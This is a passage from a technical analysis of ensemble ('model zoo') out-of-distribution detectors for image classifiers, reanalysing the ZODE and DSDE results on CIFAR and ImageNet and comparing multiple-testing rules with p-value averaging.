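The ImageNet results are very different. Xue and colleagues combined five networks in the 2022 version of their paper. The any-network rule had a TPR of 88.53%, compared with the 77.4% expected if the networks were independent. The majority vote had a TPR of 93.59%, compared with an expected 99.9%, and flagging inputs with a mean p-value below 0.05 gave 97.41%, compared with practically 100%. All three differences suggest that the networks often reject the same ID images.

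BH's own TPR also suggests that the networks are not independent. Xue and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 6.5% on ImageNet to bring the TPR close to 95%. Independent networks would have had a TPR of 93.5%, but the five networks had 94.89%, and the six in the 2024 version had 94.71%. The other rules may have used 6.5% as well, since the majority vote accepted fewer than 95% of ID images. In that case, independence would give the any-network rule a TPR of only 71.5%, even further below the observed value.

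### Two possible explanations

The errors of the CIFAR-10 networks may be unrelated. Each network rejects 5% of ID images, and which images it rejects might depend mostly on chance differences in training. But it would be odd for seven networks, mostly ResNets, to make independent errors when the more varied ImageNet networks do not.

The other possibility is a mistake in matching the scores. If the program stored each network's scores in a different random order, the seven p-values combined as if for one image would come from seven different images. They would then look independent no matter how similar the networks are.

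The OOD results provide a further clue. The CIFAR-10 majority vote in the 2022 version had a TPR of 99.64%, which fits a vote in which three of seven networks are enough to flag an input (99.62% under independence), although the text describes the rule as more than half. The published FPR95 values of the seven single networks are enough to calculate what such a vote would do on each OOD set if the networks were independent. The table gives the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, in percent:

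| OOD set | Reported for the vote | Independent networks, three votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 8.99 | 8.98 |
| Textures | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| iSUN | 6.68 | 0.49 |
| SVHN | 5.43 | 0.35 |
| LSUN | 2.46 | 0.005 |

The result on Places365 is almost exactly what independent errors would give, and the result on Textures is within the range of chance. On iSUN, SVHN and LSUN, the networks clearly tend to miss the same images. It is hard to see why errors would be strongly related on these three sets but unrelated on CIFAR-10, Places365 and Textures. A program that shuffled some datasets and not others would produce this pattern, but the published figures cannot prove that this happened.

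The difference matters more for the FPRs than for the TPR. If the networks are positively dependent, BH's TPR with correctly matched scores would probably be 95% or higher. But the low FPRs on Places365 and Textures would be partly an artifact, and the Places365 images that only one network seemed to detect would no longer be evidence that the networks complement each other.

Neither Xue and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues link to code in their papers. A rerun would settle the question if it kept the images in a fixed order and reported the correlations between the networks' scores separately for ID and OOD images.

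### What a large zoo is supposed to guarantee

Theorem 1 concerns only ID inputs. Xue and colleagues add a Theorem 2 about OOD inputs, which states that ZODE detects them with high probability if the zoo is large enough. It assumes that a fixed share $\pi$ of the models recognizes the input. The p-values of the other models are uniform, as they would be for an ID input, while those of the models that recognize it follow some other distribution $G$. The p-values as a whole then have the distribution

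$$F(u) = (1-\pi)u+\pi G(u).$$

The theorem also requires that $F'(0) = (1-\pi)+\pi G'(0)$ be greater than $1/\alpha$. BH flags an input if, for some $u$, the share of p-values at or below $u$ is at least $u/\alpha$. In a very large zoo of independent models, this share is close to $F(u)$. If $F$ rises more steeply at zero than the line $u/\alpha$, it lies above the line for small $u$, so BH flags the input.

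This condition is hard to meet. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the slope $F'(0)$ must exceed 20. If half of the models detect the input as OOD, $G'(0)$ must exceed 39, which means that very low p-values must be more than 39 times as common for those models as they are for ID inputs. If only one model in seven detects it, they must be more than 134 times as common.

BH can miss an OOD input even when many models have p-values just below 0.05. Suppose half of a very large zoo has p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, while the other half has p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as for an ID input. The slope is then $0.5 + 0.5 \times 20 = 10.5$, well below 20, and BH will usually accept the input. About 52% of the models have p-values of at most 0.05, compared with an expected 5% for an ID input, so a rule that counted such models would easily detect it.

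The proof also relies on assumptions missing from the theorem. It uses a limit theorem for independent p-values, and in the last step Xue and colleagues assume without proof that the number of correctly selected models varies little. The conclusion follows if the models are independent, because the share of models that BH selects approaches a positive number, but it may not follow if they are correlated. For example, a thousand near-copies of one network will all miss an OOD input that the network misses, so having many of them doesn't help.

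### Missed OOD inputs and drifting ID data

Theorem 2 therefore gives no bound on the FPR of a zoo with seven models, or of any other given size. A better proof could not give one without further assumptions. Magesh and colleagues note that no detector can guarantee a detection rate without some knowledge of the OOD inputs it will receive. If an OOD input gets the same scores as ID inputs on every network, no rule for combining p-values can detect it. A TPR of 95% is compatible with any FPR, so the FPR has to be measured on test sets.

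The guarantee for ID inputs also holds only while new ID inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A new camera or a change of season can lower the scores of images that still belong to the known classes. Suppose normally distributed ID scores fall by half a standard deviation after calibration. A single network with a threshold at 5% then wrongly flags 12.6% of ID inputs. Seven independent networks combined with Bonferroni's correction flag 16.6%, because each network's threshold is further out in the tail, where the same shift raises the false alarm rate by a larger factor. The BY correction and larger calibration sets do not fix this, since both assume that the ID distribution stays the same. The engineer has to keep checking the TPR on recent ID inputs and recalibrate when it falls.

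## How much do model zoos gain over the best single model?

On CIFAR-10, one of the two standard test beds, ZODE's average FPR95 was almost two thirds lower than its best member's. On ImageNet, the other, it was only about a tenth lower, and it would have been higher than the best member's if a particular one of the four test sets had been left out. Comparing a zoo with its best member is a stricter test than the usual comparison with published baselines, which a zoo can beat simply by containing one strong network.

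### Seven networks on CIFAR-10

Xue and colleagues computed the KNN score with $k=50$ on all seven CIFAR-10 networks, and Geng and colleagues ran DSDE on the same seven. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Detector | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 27.97 | 18.50 | 24.68 | 26.74 | 47.95 | 29.17 |
| ResNet-18, contrastive | 2.42 | 1.78 | 20.06 | 8.09 | 22.82 | 11.03 |
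| ResNet-34 | 26.53 | 10.22 | 29.45 | 31.65 | 36.59 | 26.89 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.31 | 7.10 | 17.32 | 20.85 | 41.35 | 20.79 |
| ResNet-101 | 25.73 | 6.65 | 19.84 | 18.42 | 40.57 | 22.24 |
| ResNet-152 | 34.96 | 7.22 | 22.30 | 20.76 | 38.57 | 24.76 |
| DenseNet | 10.22 | 7.90 | 10.87 | 20.78 | 50.14 | 19.98 |
| ZODE | 2.12 | 1.50 | 5.48 | 0.16 | 9.91 | 3.83 |
| DSDE | 1.92 | 1.37 | 4.89 | 0.12 | 8.26 | 3.31 |

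The contrastively trained ResNet-18 is both the best member on average and the strongest published baseline, at 11.07%, so the ensembles' gain is the same against either. Both ensembles beat every member on every test set. Even picking the best member for each OOD set, which requires knowing the set in advance, would give an average of 9.20%.

ZODE gained only 0.3 points each on SVHN and LSUN, where the contrastive network left little room for improvement. Nearly all of the gain came from iSUN, Textures and Places365. Textures and Places365 account for 58% of it, and they are the sets on which the networks' errors look suspiciously independent. On SVHN, LSUN and iSUN alone, ZODE still improves substantially on the contrastive network, averaging 3.0% compared with 8.1%.

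DSDE is not an independent replication of ZODE. The two papers share several authors, and DSDE's results for the BH rule match ZODE's to the second decimal on every test set, so both probably used the same stored scores.

The gain is also large on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, Xue and colleagues report an FPR95 of 18.29% for ZODE, compared with 38.83% to 52.24% for the seven individual networks. AUROC rose from 92.75% for the best member to 97.12% for ZODE. Xia and Bouganis gained only two points on closely related ImageNet classes by combining five networks with different seeds.

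If ZODE behaved like plain averaging of normally distributed scores, a drop to 18.29% would imply a correlation of about 0.36 between the networks, far below the roughly 0.8 for networks that differ only in their seeds. Differences in depth, architecture and training loss could explain some of the lower correlation. But six of the seven are conventional networks trained on the same images with the same loss, so a mistake in matching the scores is a possible explanation here too.

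### Scores other than KNN

ZODE and DSDE also improved on the published or average results for other scores, though by smaller factors. These are the average FPR95s on CIFAR-10, in percent. ODIN is a variant of MSP that uses a temperature and slightly perturbs each input.

| Score | One ResNet-18 | ZODE | Baseline in *DSDE* | DSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.67 | 37.05 | 49.87 | 34.86 |
| ODIN | 36.16 | – | 42.02 | 15.42 |
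| Energy | 38.02 | 25.21 | 33.68 | 22.31 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.94 | 21.56 | – | – |
| KNN | 29.17 | 3.83 | 22.14 | 3.31 |

Neither baseline column shows the best member. The first holds results for one ResNet-18, which was the weakest of the seven networks with KNN. In the second, the KNN figures that Geng and colleagues give for each test set are exactly the means of the seven members, so their other baselines are probably means as well. (They print 20.74% as the overall KNN average, but that is the SVHN figure. The five test sets average 22.14%.) The zoo can therefore be compared with its best member only for KNN.

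With the energy score, the zoo probably did worse than its best member on iSUN, where DSDE had an FPR95 of 13.88%, against 11.09% for the baseline. If that baseline is a mean over the members, the best member's FPR95 was at most 11.09%. ZODE with the Mahalanobis score also did worse than the published single-network result on SVHN (18.24% against 9.24%) and iSUN (7.17% against 6.02%).

### CIFAR-100 as the training data

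With CIFAR-100 as ID, the contrastive network drops out and six members remain. DenseNet was the best of them on average. Geng and colleagues report these results with the KNN score, in percent:

| OOD set | DenseNet, FPR95 | DSDE, FPR95 | DenseNet, AUROC | DSDE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.68 | 34.21 | 89.99 | 90.29 |
| LSUN | 53.46 | 52.22 | 83.76 | 81.87 |
| iSUN | 37.55 | 37.18 | 92.50 | 90.90 |
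| Textures | 26.12 | 14.36 | 93.94 | 97.39 |
| Places365 | 86.96 | 68.44 | 69.60 | 85.64 |
| Average | 48.75 | 41.28 | 85.96 | 89.22 |

DSDE's average FPR95 was 7.5 points lower than DenseNet's, a relative reduction of 15%, compared with 70% on CIFAR-10. Half of the 7.5-point gain came from Places365, where DenseNet was the worst of the six models. DSDE's FPR95 on that set was 18.5 points lower than DenseNet's but only 9 points lower than that of the best model, ResNet-50 (77.30%).

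On LSUN and iSUN, the ensemble's FPR95 was only slightly better than DenseNet's, and its AUROC was worse. On LSUN, its AUROC was also slightly below those of ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. The small gains in FPR95 may not be real. *DSDE* gives the ensemble's TPR as 94.62% in one table and 94.96% in another. If 94.62% is correct, the ensemble rejected more ID images than DenseNet did. Assuming its combined score is normally distributed, matching DenseNet's TPR would then add about 1.4 points to its FPR95 on these two sets, enough to cancel both gains.

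### ImageNet before and after DINOv2

In 2022, Xue and colleagues built a zoo of five networks for ImageNet: a contrastively trained ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101 (a convolutional network) and three versions of SwinV2 (a vision transformer). In 2024 they added DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. All used the KNN score. The table shows FPR95 in percent, with the individual networks' results taken from the 2024 paper.

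| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 30.52 | 48.70 | 58.78 | 15.46 | 38.37 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 15.11 | 55.85 | 61.54 | 25.99 | 39.62 |
| SwinV2-B256 | 9.30 | 58.09 | 58.45 | 41.33 | 41.79 |
| SwinV2-B384 | 5.65 | 49.66 | 52.03 | 38.39 | 36.43 |
| SwinV2-L256 | 7.03 | 51.98 | 53.55 | 39.15 | 37.93 |
| DINOv2 | 3.84 | 29.84 | 38.47 | 35.74 | 26.97 |
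| ZODE, five networks (2022) | 5.01 | 48.87 | 53.96 | 4.57 | 28.10 |
| ZODE, six networks (2024) | 2.27 | 41.74 | 49.37 | 3.17 | 24.14 |

The 2022 zoo had an average FPR95 of 28.10%, compared with 36.47% for its best member (SwinV2-B384, in that year's measurements). All of the improvement came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 38.37% to 4.57%. On the other three datasets, the zoo averaged 35.9% and SwinV2-B384 averaged 35.8%.

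DINOv2 alone beat the whole 2022 zoo. The 2024 zoo, which includes DINOv2, beat DINOv2 alone by 2.8 points on average, but only because of Textures, where it was 32.6 points better. It was 1.6 points better on iNaturalist, 11.9 points worse on SUN and 10.9 points worse on Places. Without Textures, DINOv2 averaged 24.1% and the 2024 zoo 31.1% (lower is better).

DINOv2 also accounts for most of the drop that Xue and colleagues emphasize, from 38.47% for the best published baseline to 24.14%. Replacing the baseline's network with DINOv2 achieves 11.5 points of that 14.3-point drop without any ensemble.

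*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for DINOv2 from a separate test, which used a smaller version, ViT-B/14, with KNN on the same four sources of OOD images. The average FPR95 was 28.34% in the main comparison and 29.27% elsewhere in the paper. DINOv2 was also much weaker on SUN and Places than on iNaturalist.

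The BH thresholds help explain how a zoo of six networks could do worse than DINOv2 alone. At the $\alpha$ of 6.5% that Xue and colleagues used, DINOv2 can flag an image without support from the other five networks only if its p-value is at most 0.0108, instead of 0.05. If its scores on SUN are normally distributed, DINOv2 would miss about 55% of the images at that threshold, up from 30%. The other networks catch some of these images, which lowers the zoo's miss rate to 42%. BH gives every network the same weight, so a strong network loses more from the stricter threshold than it gains from weak networks.

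The other networks help much more on Textures, because the networks miss different images there. When Xue and colleagues flagged an image if any of the six networks did, they missed only 0.46% of the Textures images, compared with 16.59% of SUN and 23.99% of Places. Many SUN and Places images get no low p-value from any of the six networks, so no rule that counts low p-values can flag them.

The results also suggest that a smaller zoo might be enough. DINOv2 was the best member on three test sets, and the contrastive ResNet-50 was the best on Textures. Choosing the better of these two for each set gives an average of 21.9%, lower than the six-network zoo. A real detector couldn't make that choice because it wouldn't know which set an image came from, but it would be sensible to test these two networks together before adding the other four.

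### Choices that affect the ImageNet comparison

For the contrastive ResNet-50, Xue and colleagues used the published neighbor count of $k=1000$. For the other networks, they tried several values between 100 and 1,000 (up to 5,000 in 2022) and chose the one with the lowest FPR. Measuring FPR requires OOD images, yet they state in the same paper that tuning and model selection can rely only on ID data. If the OOD images came from the test sets, all the tuned results are somewhat too good.

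This tuning favors both the zoo and its members over the published baselines, but it does not clearly favor the zoo over its members, since they share the same $k$. It also makes the figures less informative about a deployed detector, because an engineer would have to guess $k$ or tune it on some other OOD set. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) finds that a detector's performance can vary significantly with the OOD set used for tuning.

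ZODE's advantage over the best single model on CIFAR-10 does not depend on fixing $k$ at 50. With $k=1$, Xue and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 4.89% for ZODE and 12.47% for the best single model. Some single networks were much more sensitive to $k$. For example, the ordinary ResNet-18's FPR95 on SVHN was 50.34% with $k=1$ and 27.97% with $k=50$.

The choice of $\alpha$ is less of a problem, because raising it to 6.5% required only ID images. The increase was slightly too large and gave the six-network zoo a TPR of 94.71% instead of 95%. If the combined score were normally distributed, correcting this would raise the zoo's average FPR95 by roughly 0.6 points, which would still be a little over two points better than DINOv2's.

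The networks also differ in their training data. The published baselines use ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K. The zoo's ResNeXt-101 was pre-trained on about a billion images, and DINOv2 was also trained on a far larger collection than ImageNet-1K, possibly including the OOD classes. The 2022 paper nevertheless labels every method in its ImageNet comparison as based on ImageNet-1K data only. An engineer who can download these networks has no reason to avoid them, but the extra data helps explain why the zoo beats the baselines. The comparison with DINOv2 alone is fairer because both sides can use that network.

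### Larger zoos and the resolution of the images

The seven CIFAR-10 networks were themselves a selection. According to *Supplementary Material for Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection*, which accompanies the 2024 ZODE paper, Xue and colleagues assembled more than 20 networks and "handpicked" seven with superior performance. If they judged performance on the OOD test sets, an arbitrary group of seven would probably do worse. The complete zoo did better still, with an average FPR95 of 1.62%, so the selection does not seem to have exaggerated what a zoo can achieve. But the lower figure depends heavily on three SwinV2 networks with a strange pattern of results (FPR95 in percent):

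| OOD set | SwinV2-B256 | SwinV2-B384 | SwinV2-L256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 14.09 | 28.23 | 7.87 |
| LSUN | 24.98 | 40.62 | 14.59 |
| iSUN | 61.61 | 57.80 | 20.50 |
| Textures | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Places365 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.71 |

LSUN, iSUN and Places365 all consist mostly of scenes. It is hard to see why SwinV2-B256 would accept 61.61% of the iSUN images as CIFAR-10 but only 1.14% of the Places365 images, especially since Places365 was the hardest set for all seven networks in the smaller zoo.

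A simple explanation is image resolution. SwinV2 takes much larger inputs than CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images, which look blurry once enlarged. SVHN images are equally small, and CIFAR benchmarks usually use versions of LSUN and iSUN already reduced to 32 pixels. Textures and Places365 normally come as larger photographs. If the code resized them directly to SwinV2's input size, they stayed sharp, and the networks could separate them from CIFAR-10 by sharpness alone. The supplement's explanation is instead that SwinV2 contributes complementary image features. Shrinking every OOD image to 32 pixels before enlarging it would show which explanation is right.

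*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Bhuyan enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 pixels and tested three pre-trained networks. All three reached AUROCs of at least 99.9% on Textures and on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, but none did so on the small images of SVHN or CIFAR-100. Bhuyan attributes the near-perfect results to how different such photographs look from CIFAR-10's objects. Sharpness could again be part of that difference.

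The complete zoo gains little where resolution is unlikely to help. On SVHN, LSUN and iSUN, its FPR95 averaged 2.7%, compared with 3.0% for the handpicked seven. FPR95 fell from 2.12% to 0.11% on SVHN but rose slightly on LSUN and iSUN. Geng and colleagues saw a similar rise on LSUN, from 1.37% to 1.66%, when they expanded DSDE's zoo from seven networks to 18. Larger zoos normally have this effect because the first BH threshold falls, from 0.0071 with seven networks to 0.0028 with 18, so a network needs a smaller p-value to flag an image on its own.

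A larger zoo can also change which single network is the right one to compare against. SwinV2-L256 averages 8.74% on CIFAR-10, better than the contrastive ResNet-18's 11.03%. Without Textures and Places365, however, SwinV2-L256 averages 14.3%, and the contrastive network is again better at 8.1%.

### Can an engineer identify the best network in advance?

Xue and colleagues argue for a zoo because there is no clear guidance for choosing a pre-trained network in advance. With KNN on CIFAR-10, the best and worst networks were 32.54 points apart on SVHN, and nobody has the relevant OOD data before deployment. *MetaOOD* (2024), which tries to automate the choice of a detector, starts from the same constraint. It distinguishes its task from ZODE's because ZODE picks a group of networks for each input rather than settling on one.

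For an engineer who doesn't know which network is best, the right comparison is between ZODE and the average network in the zoo, and ZODE's gains over that average are large. On CIFAR-10, the seven networks average 22.1%, compared with 3.83% for ZODE. On ImageNet, the six networks average 36.9%, compared with 24.14% for ZODE.

Choosing the ImageNet network by classification accuracy would not have led to the best detector, DINOv2, either. Xue and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.8% for DINOv2, compared with 84.8% for the ResNeXt-101 and more than 84% for each of the SwinV2 networks. An engineer who chose the ResNeXt-101 for its accuracy would have had an average FPR95 of 39.62%.

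But engineers usually have some evidence about which model will do best. Sun and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that contrastive training greatly improves KNN on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which points to the best member of the CIFAR-10 zoo. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues compared six families of pre-trained vision models on ImageNet, and DINOv2 with KNN did best by a wide margin. Engineers can use such results without OOD data of their own. The results may not carry over to other kinds of images, such as medical scans, where a zoo would be more useful as protection against picking a poor model.

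Using a zoo doesn't entirely avoid the problem of model selection, because someone still has to decide which models to include. Adding DINOv2 lowered ZODE's average by four points. Any reason to include a network of DINOv2's quality is also a reason to consider using it alone.

### The computing cost

A zoo of $m$ networks needs $m$ forward passes for each input and, with the KNN score, $m$ nearest-neighbor searches. Xue and colleagues write that the extra computation doesn't increase detection time because it happens before deployment, but only the calibration set is scored before deployment. Running the networks in parallel shortens detection time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

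Stopping early saves computation only on flagged inputs. If the first network's p-value is at most $\alpha/m$, BH will flag the input regardless of the other networks' p-values, so the detector can skip those networks. It can never accept an input before running the last network, since that network might still have a p-value below $\alpha/m$. When most inputs are ID, the detector therefore still averages close to $m$ passes per input.

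A zoo also needs more memory than a single model. The stored calibration scores are only a small part of this. For six networks and 50,000 calibration images, they take up 1.2 megabytes at four bytes each. KNN also stores the training features for every network in the zoo. For a network with 2,048 features and ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, these take up about 10 gigabytes unless the engineer keeps only a sample.

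### Newer ensembles and newer single models

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of the ZODE or DSDE experiments. The closest recent test is Bhuyan's, which combines three very different networks: CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50. The method, EncMin2L, leaves these networks unchanged but trains two diffusion models on the ID features of each, one on the raw features and one on standardized features. Each diffusion model estimates how likely an image's features are under the ID distribution, and EncMin2L converts the estimate into a p-value. For each network, it takes the lower of the two p-values and rescales it to be uniform on ID images again. It then takes the lowest of the three results.

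The AUROCs (in percent) with CIFAR-10 as ID show both the benefit and the drawback of using a model zoo. For each single network, the table uses the version that Bhuyan lists in the main comparison.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, diffusion | 97.7 | 84.1 | 90.7 |
| DINOv2, diffusion | 86.8 | 96.4 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50, diffusion | 76.2 | 77.0 | 98.1 |
| EncMin2L | 95.1 | 94.2 | 96.3 |
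| DINOv2, KNN | 97.8 | 97.6 | 86.7 |

On each test set, a different single network beats the ensemble, but each of these networks does much worse on at least one other test set. The ensemble scores at least 94.2% on all of them. This makes it a safer choice when the kind of OOD input is unknown, though it scores two or three points lower than the best single network for a given test set.

Whether the ensemble is worthwhile depends on what counts as OOD. CIFAR-10C consists of CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, so its images still belong to the classifier's classes. By the usual definition they are ID, and a detector that flags them is wrong. DINOv2 with the plain KNN score clearly beats the ensemble on the other two sets, with an FPR95 of 15.7% against 30.9% on SVHN and 11.0% against 25.5% on CIFAR-100. Removing the ResNet-50 from the ensemble raises its AUROC on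 both of these sets by about one point, so that network helps only with the corrupted images.

With CIFAR-100 as ID, DINOv2 with KNN again beats the ensemble on both small-image sets. Its AUROC is 93.0% versus 89.2% on CIFAR-10, and 88.1% versus 80.6% on SVHN.

Bhuyan also tries to predict from ID data alone what each network will detect. One measure is the share of the variation in estimated log-likelihood across images that their class explains, which had a rank correlation of 0.77 with AUROC on CIFAR-100. Another is how far the log-likelihood falls when blur and noise are added to the ID images, which ranked the detectors perfectly on CIFAR-10C. These measures would help an engineer choose ensemble members without OOD data, but the evidence is limited to six detectors from three networks. The CIFAR-10C test is also easy, because it uses one set of corruptions to predict how well the detectors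 will detect others.

The same study found rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.39 between the networks' log-likelihoods on ID images, even though CLIP, DINOv2 and the ResNet-50 have little in common. This makes the near-perfect independence of ZODE's seven CIFAR-10 networks even harder to explain.

Newer single models have also caught up with the ImageNet zoo. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses one CLIP network to compare each image with text labels, including labels for things outside the ID classes. Its average FPR95 on the same four OOD sources is 26.92%, almost the same as DINOv2's with KNN. The CLIP method has a lower FPR95 than the six-network zoo on SUN (22.35% against 41.74%) and Places (40.38% against 49.37%), but a much higher one on Textures (42.79% against 3.17%).

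Zhao and colleagues lowered the average to 17.01% with a single fine-tuned DINOv2. They replaced its last block with several specialized copies, each trained on a group of related ImageNet classes, and added a small router that sends each image to one of them. Each image still needs only one forward pass. The method requires training, so it isn't post hoc. Ordinary fine-tuning made DINOv2 worse on three of the four test sets. Even the model with specialized copies accepts 18.58% of the Textures images, so the old zoo is still clearly better on Textures, the test set that produced most of its gain.

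## Is multiple testing better than averaging?

Xue and colleagues compared ZODE with simpler ways of combining the same p-values and concluded that the BH rule was better. Their figures support this much less clearly than the text suggests, because the rules accepted different shares of ID images. The table also includes the rules that Geng and colleagues tested on the same seven CIFAR-10 networks. All values are percentages, with FPR and AUROC averaged over the OOD sets.

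| Rule | CIFAR-10: TPR | FPR | AUROC | ImageNet: TPR | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model flags | 69.87 | 0.19 | 98.78 | 85.76 | 10.42 | 94.46 |
| Bonferroni | 95.07 | 5.71 | 98.84 | – | – | – |
| BH (ZODE) | 94.96 | 3.83 | 99.12 | 94.71 | 24.14 | 94.59 |
| DSDE | 94.91 | 3.31 | 99.18 | – | – | – |
| BY | 98.11 | 12.54 | 99.12 | 98.23 | 42.21 | 94.24 |
| Three votes | 99.64 | 4.79 | 99.89 | – | – | – |
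| Four votes | 99.98 | 12.11 | 99.95 | 95.41 | 29.84 | 93.98 |
| Mean p-value | 100.00 | 27.92 | 99.98 | 98.06 | 44.42 | 93.91 |

### Why these FPRs cannot be ranked

BH had a much lower FPR than the mean on CIFAR-10 (3.83% versus 27.92%), but it also rejected one in twenty ID images, while the mean rejected almost none. Any detector can lower its FPR by rejecting more inputs, so comparing these two FPRs alone is unfair to the mean.

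BH and BY show how much the choice of cutoff matters. The BY thresholds are the BH thresholds divided by a constant, so the two rules rank all inputs in the same order and differ only in their cutoff. On ImageNet, switching from BH to BY raised the TPR by 3.5 points, from 94.71% to 98.23%, and the FPR by 18 points, from 24.14% to 42.21%.

For such cases, Xue and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing FPRs when the TPRs are similar and AUROCs when they are not. By that standard, the mean and both votes beat BH on CIFAR-10. Comparing the three-vote rule with Bonferroni or BY doesn't require AUROC, because the three-vote rule accepted more ID images and missed fewer OOD images than either.

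BH and BY should have identical AUROCs because they rank inputs identically, yet their ImageNet AUROCs differ by 0.35 points. Xue and colleagues traced each ROC curve over a grid of target levels. With six networks, BY at its loosest level corresponds to BH at about 41%, so BY's curve probably stops early. The same problem may explain a much larger gap in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, where BH and BY with the MSP score had almost the same FPR95 (49.56% and 49.76%) but AUROCs of 92.58% and 67.73%.

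### Recalibrating every rule to the same TPR

A multiple-testing rule ranks inputs by how suspicious they are and sets a threshold that should accept a given share of ID inputs. With held-out ID images, an engineer can set such a threshold for any rule by running every network on the same images and choosing a threshold on the combined number that 95% of the images pass, as described earlier for pooled p-values.

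A vote is recalibrated by changing the cutoff for each p-value. A rule that requires four votes out of seven flags an input if its fourth-lowest p-value is below the cutoff. If the seven networks are independent, this rule accepts 99.98% of ID inputs at a cutoff of 0.05 and 95% at 0.225.

The papers do not report recalibrated FPRs, but the CIFAR-10 AUROCs are high enough to limit them. One minus the AUROC equals the average FPR over all TPRs from 0% to 100%. Since FPR can only rise with TPR, it is at least FPR95 over the last 5% of that range, so

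$$\text{FPR95} \le \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{0.05}.$$

This gives at most 0.5% for the mean p-value, allowing for rounding. The limit is 1.1% for four votes and 2.3% for three. All three limits are below BH's 3.83%, so the published ranking of BH and the mean reverses when both accept 95% of ID images.

However, the doubt about whether the CIFAR-10 scores were matched correctly affects the mean much more than BH. Averaging works so well here because the p-values of an ID image appear to be independent, which allows a threshold of 0.32. If the networks' normal scores had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would be about 0.15. If the networks were identical, it would be 0.05, and at that threshold the mean misses 27.92% of OOD images. BH's TPR is 95% whether the networks are independent or identical. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore strong evidence for averaging only if the p-values really are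 independent.

The multiple-testing rules have similar enough TPRs on CIFAR-10 to compare their FPRs directly. DSDE's TPR was 0.05 points lower than BH's. Judging by the difference between BH and BY, that accounts for at most about 0.14 points of DSDE's half-point advantage in FPR. BH's advantage of nearly two points over Bonferroni also holds after allowing for the difference in TPR.

### ImageNet, where the answer depends on the test set

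The ImageNet networks often reject the same ID images, as expected, so this comparison is more trustworthy. Here the mean has a slightly lower average AUROC than BH, but the individual differences are large and go in both directions. The table also compares the FPRs of BY and the mean, which had almost equal TPRs. Because BY ranks inputs in the same order as BH, this effectively compares BH with the mean at a TPR of about 98%.

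| OOD set | BH, AUROC | Mean, AUROC | BY, FPR at 98.23% TPR | Mean, FPR at 98.06% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 99.09 | 98.99 | 8.76 | 9.86 |
| SUN | 91.29 | 92.42 | 72.94 | 56.34 |
| Places | 88.88 | 90.07 | 74.66 | 60.79 |
| Textures | 99.12 | 94.17 | 12.48 | 50.67 |
| Average | 94.59 | 93.91 | 42.21 | 44.42 |

The mean's miss rate was about 17 points lower than BH's on SUN and 14 points lower on Places, but 38 points higher on Textures. BH has the higher average AUROC, but without Textures the mean leads by 93.8% to 93.1%. Xue and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2022 for the earlier test with five networks, where the mean's AUROC was 1.1 points higher than BH's on both SUN and Places and 5.4 points lower on Textures.

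Averaging also closes much of the gap between BH and the best single network. DINOv2 alone had an AUROC of 92.66% on SUN and 89.84% on Places. Averaging the p-values of all six networks gave an AUROC within a quarter of a point of DINOv2's on SUN and slightly higher on Places.

Xue and colleagues in effect recalibrated BH on ID data by raising $\alpha$ to 6.5%, but they did not adjust the other rules to reach the same TPR, so the comparison treats the rules unequally in this respect.

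### Sparse and dense signals

Statisticians have long known that rules based on the smallest p-values are better at finding a strong signal that shows up in only a few of many tests (a sparse signal), while sums and averages are better at finding a weak signal that shows up in many of them (a dense signal).

In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) worked out where the change happens in regression problems with many possible effects. Their result suggests that, with 10,000 possible effects, a sum-of-squares test is close to optimal if at least about 100 are real, whereas multiple comparisons are optimal if no more than about 10 are. BH belongs with the rules for sparse signals. According to *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, procedures that control the false discovery rate can detect sparse signals only down to the same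 limit as the minimum p-value. This is consistent with the ImageNet results, where ranking images by their lowest p-value alone, as the any-model rule does, gave an AUROC of 94.46%, almost as high as BH's 94.59%.

These theorems concern very large numbers of tests, but the pattern also appears with numbers typical of a model zoo. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) compared combination rules with Bonferroni in simulations with as few as five tests. The combination rules had the largest advantage when all the tests carried a signal. They also beat a minimum p-value recalibrated for dependence, provided the signal was dense and the tests were only weakly correlated.

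Two invented inputs show how this works with seven networks. Input A has p-values 0.002, 0.35, 0.42, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.88, so it is very unusual for one network but not for the others. Input B has p-values 0.07, 0.10, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.35, so it is slightly unusual for every network. The thresholds below accept 95% of ID inputs if the networks are independent.

| Rule's number | Flags if | Input A | Input B |
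|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest p-value | below 0.0073 | 0.002, flag | 0.07, accept |
| BH combined p-value | at most 0.05 | 0.014, flag | 0.31, accept |
| Fisher's sum | above 23.7 | 19.4, accept | 25.0, flag |
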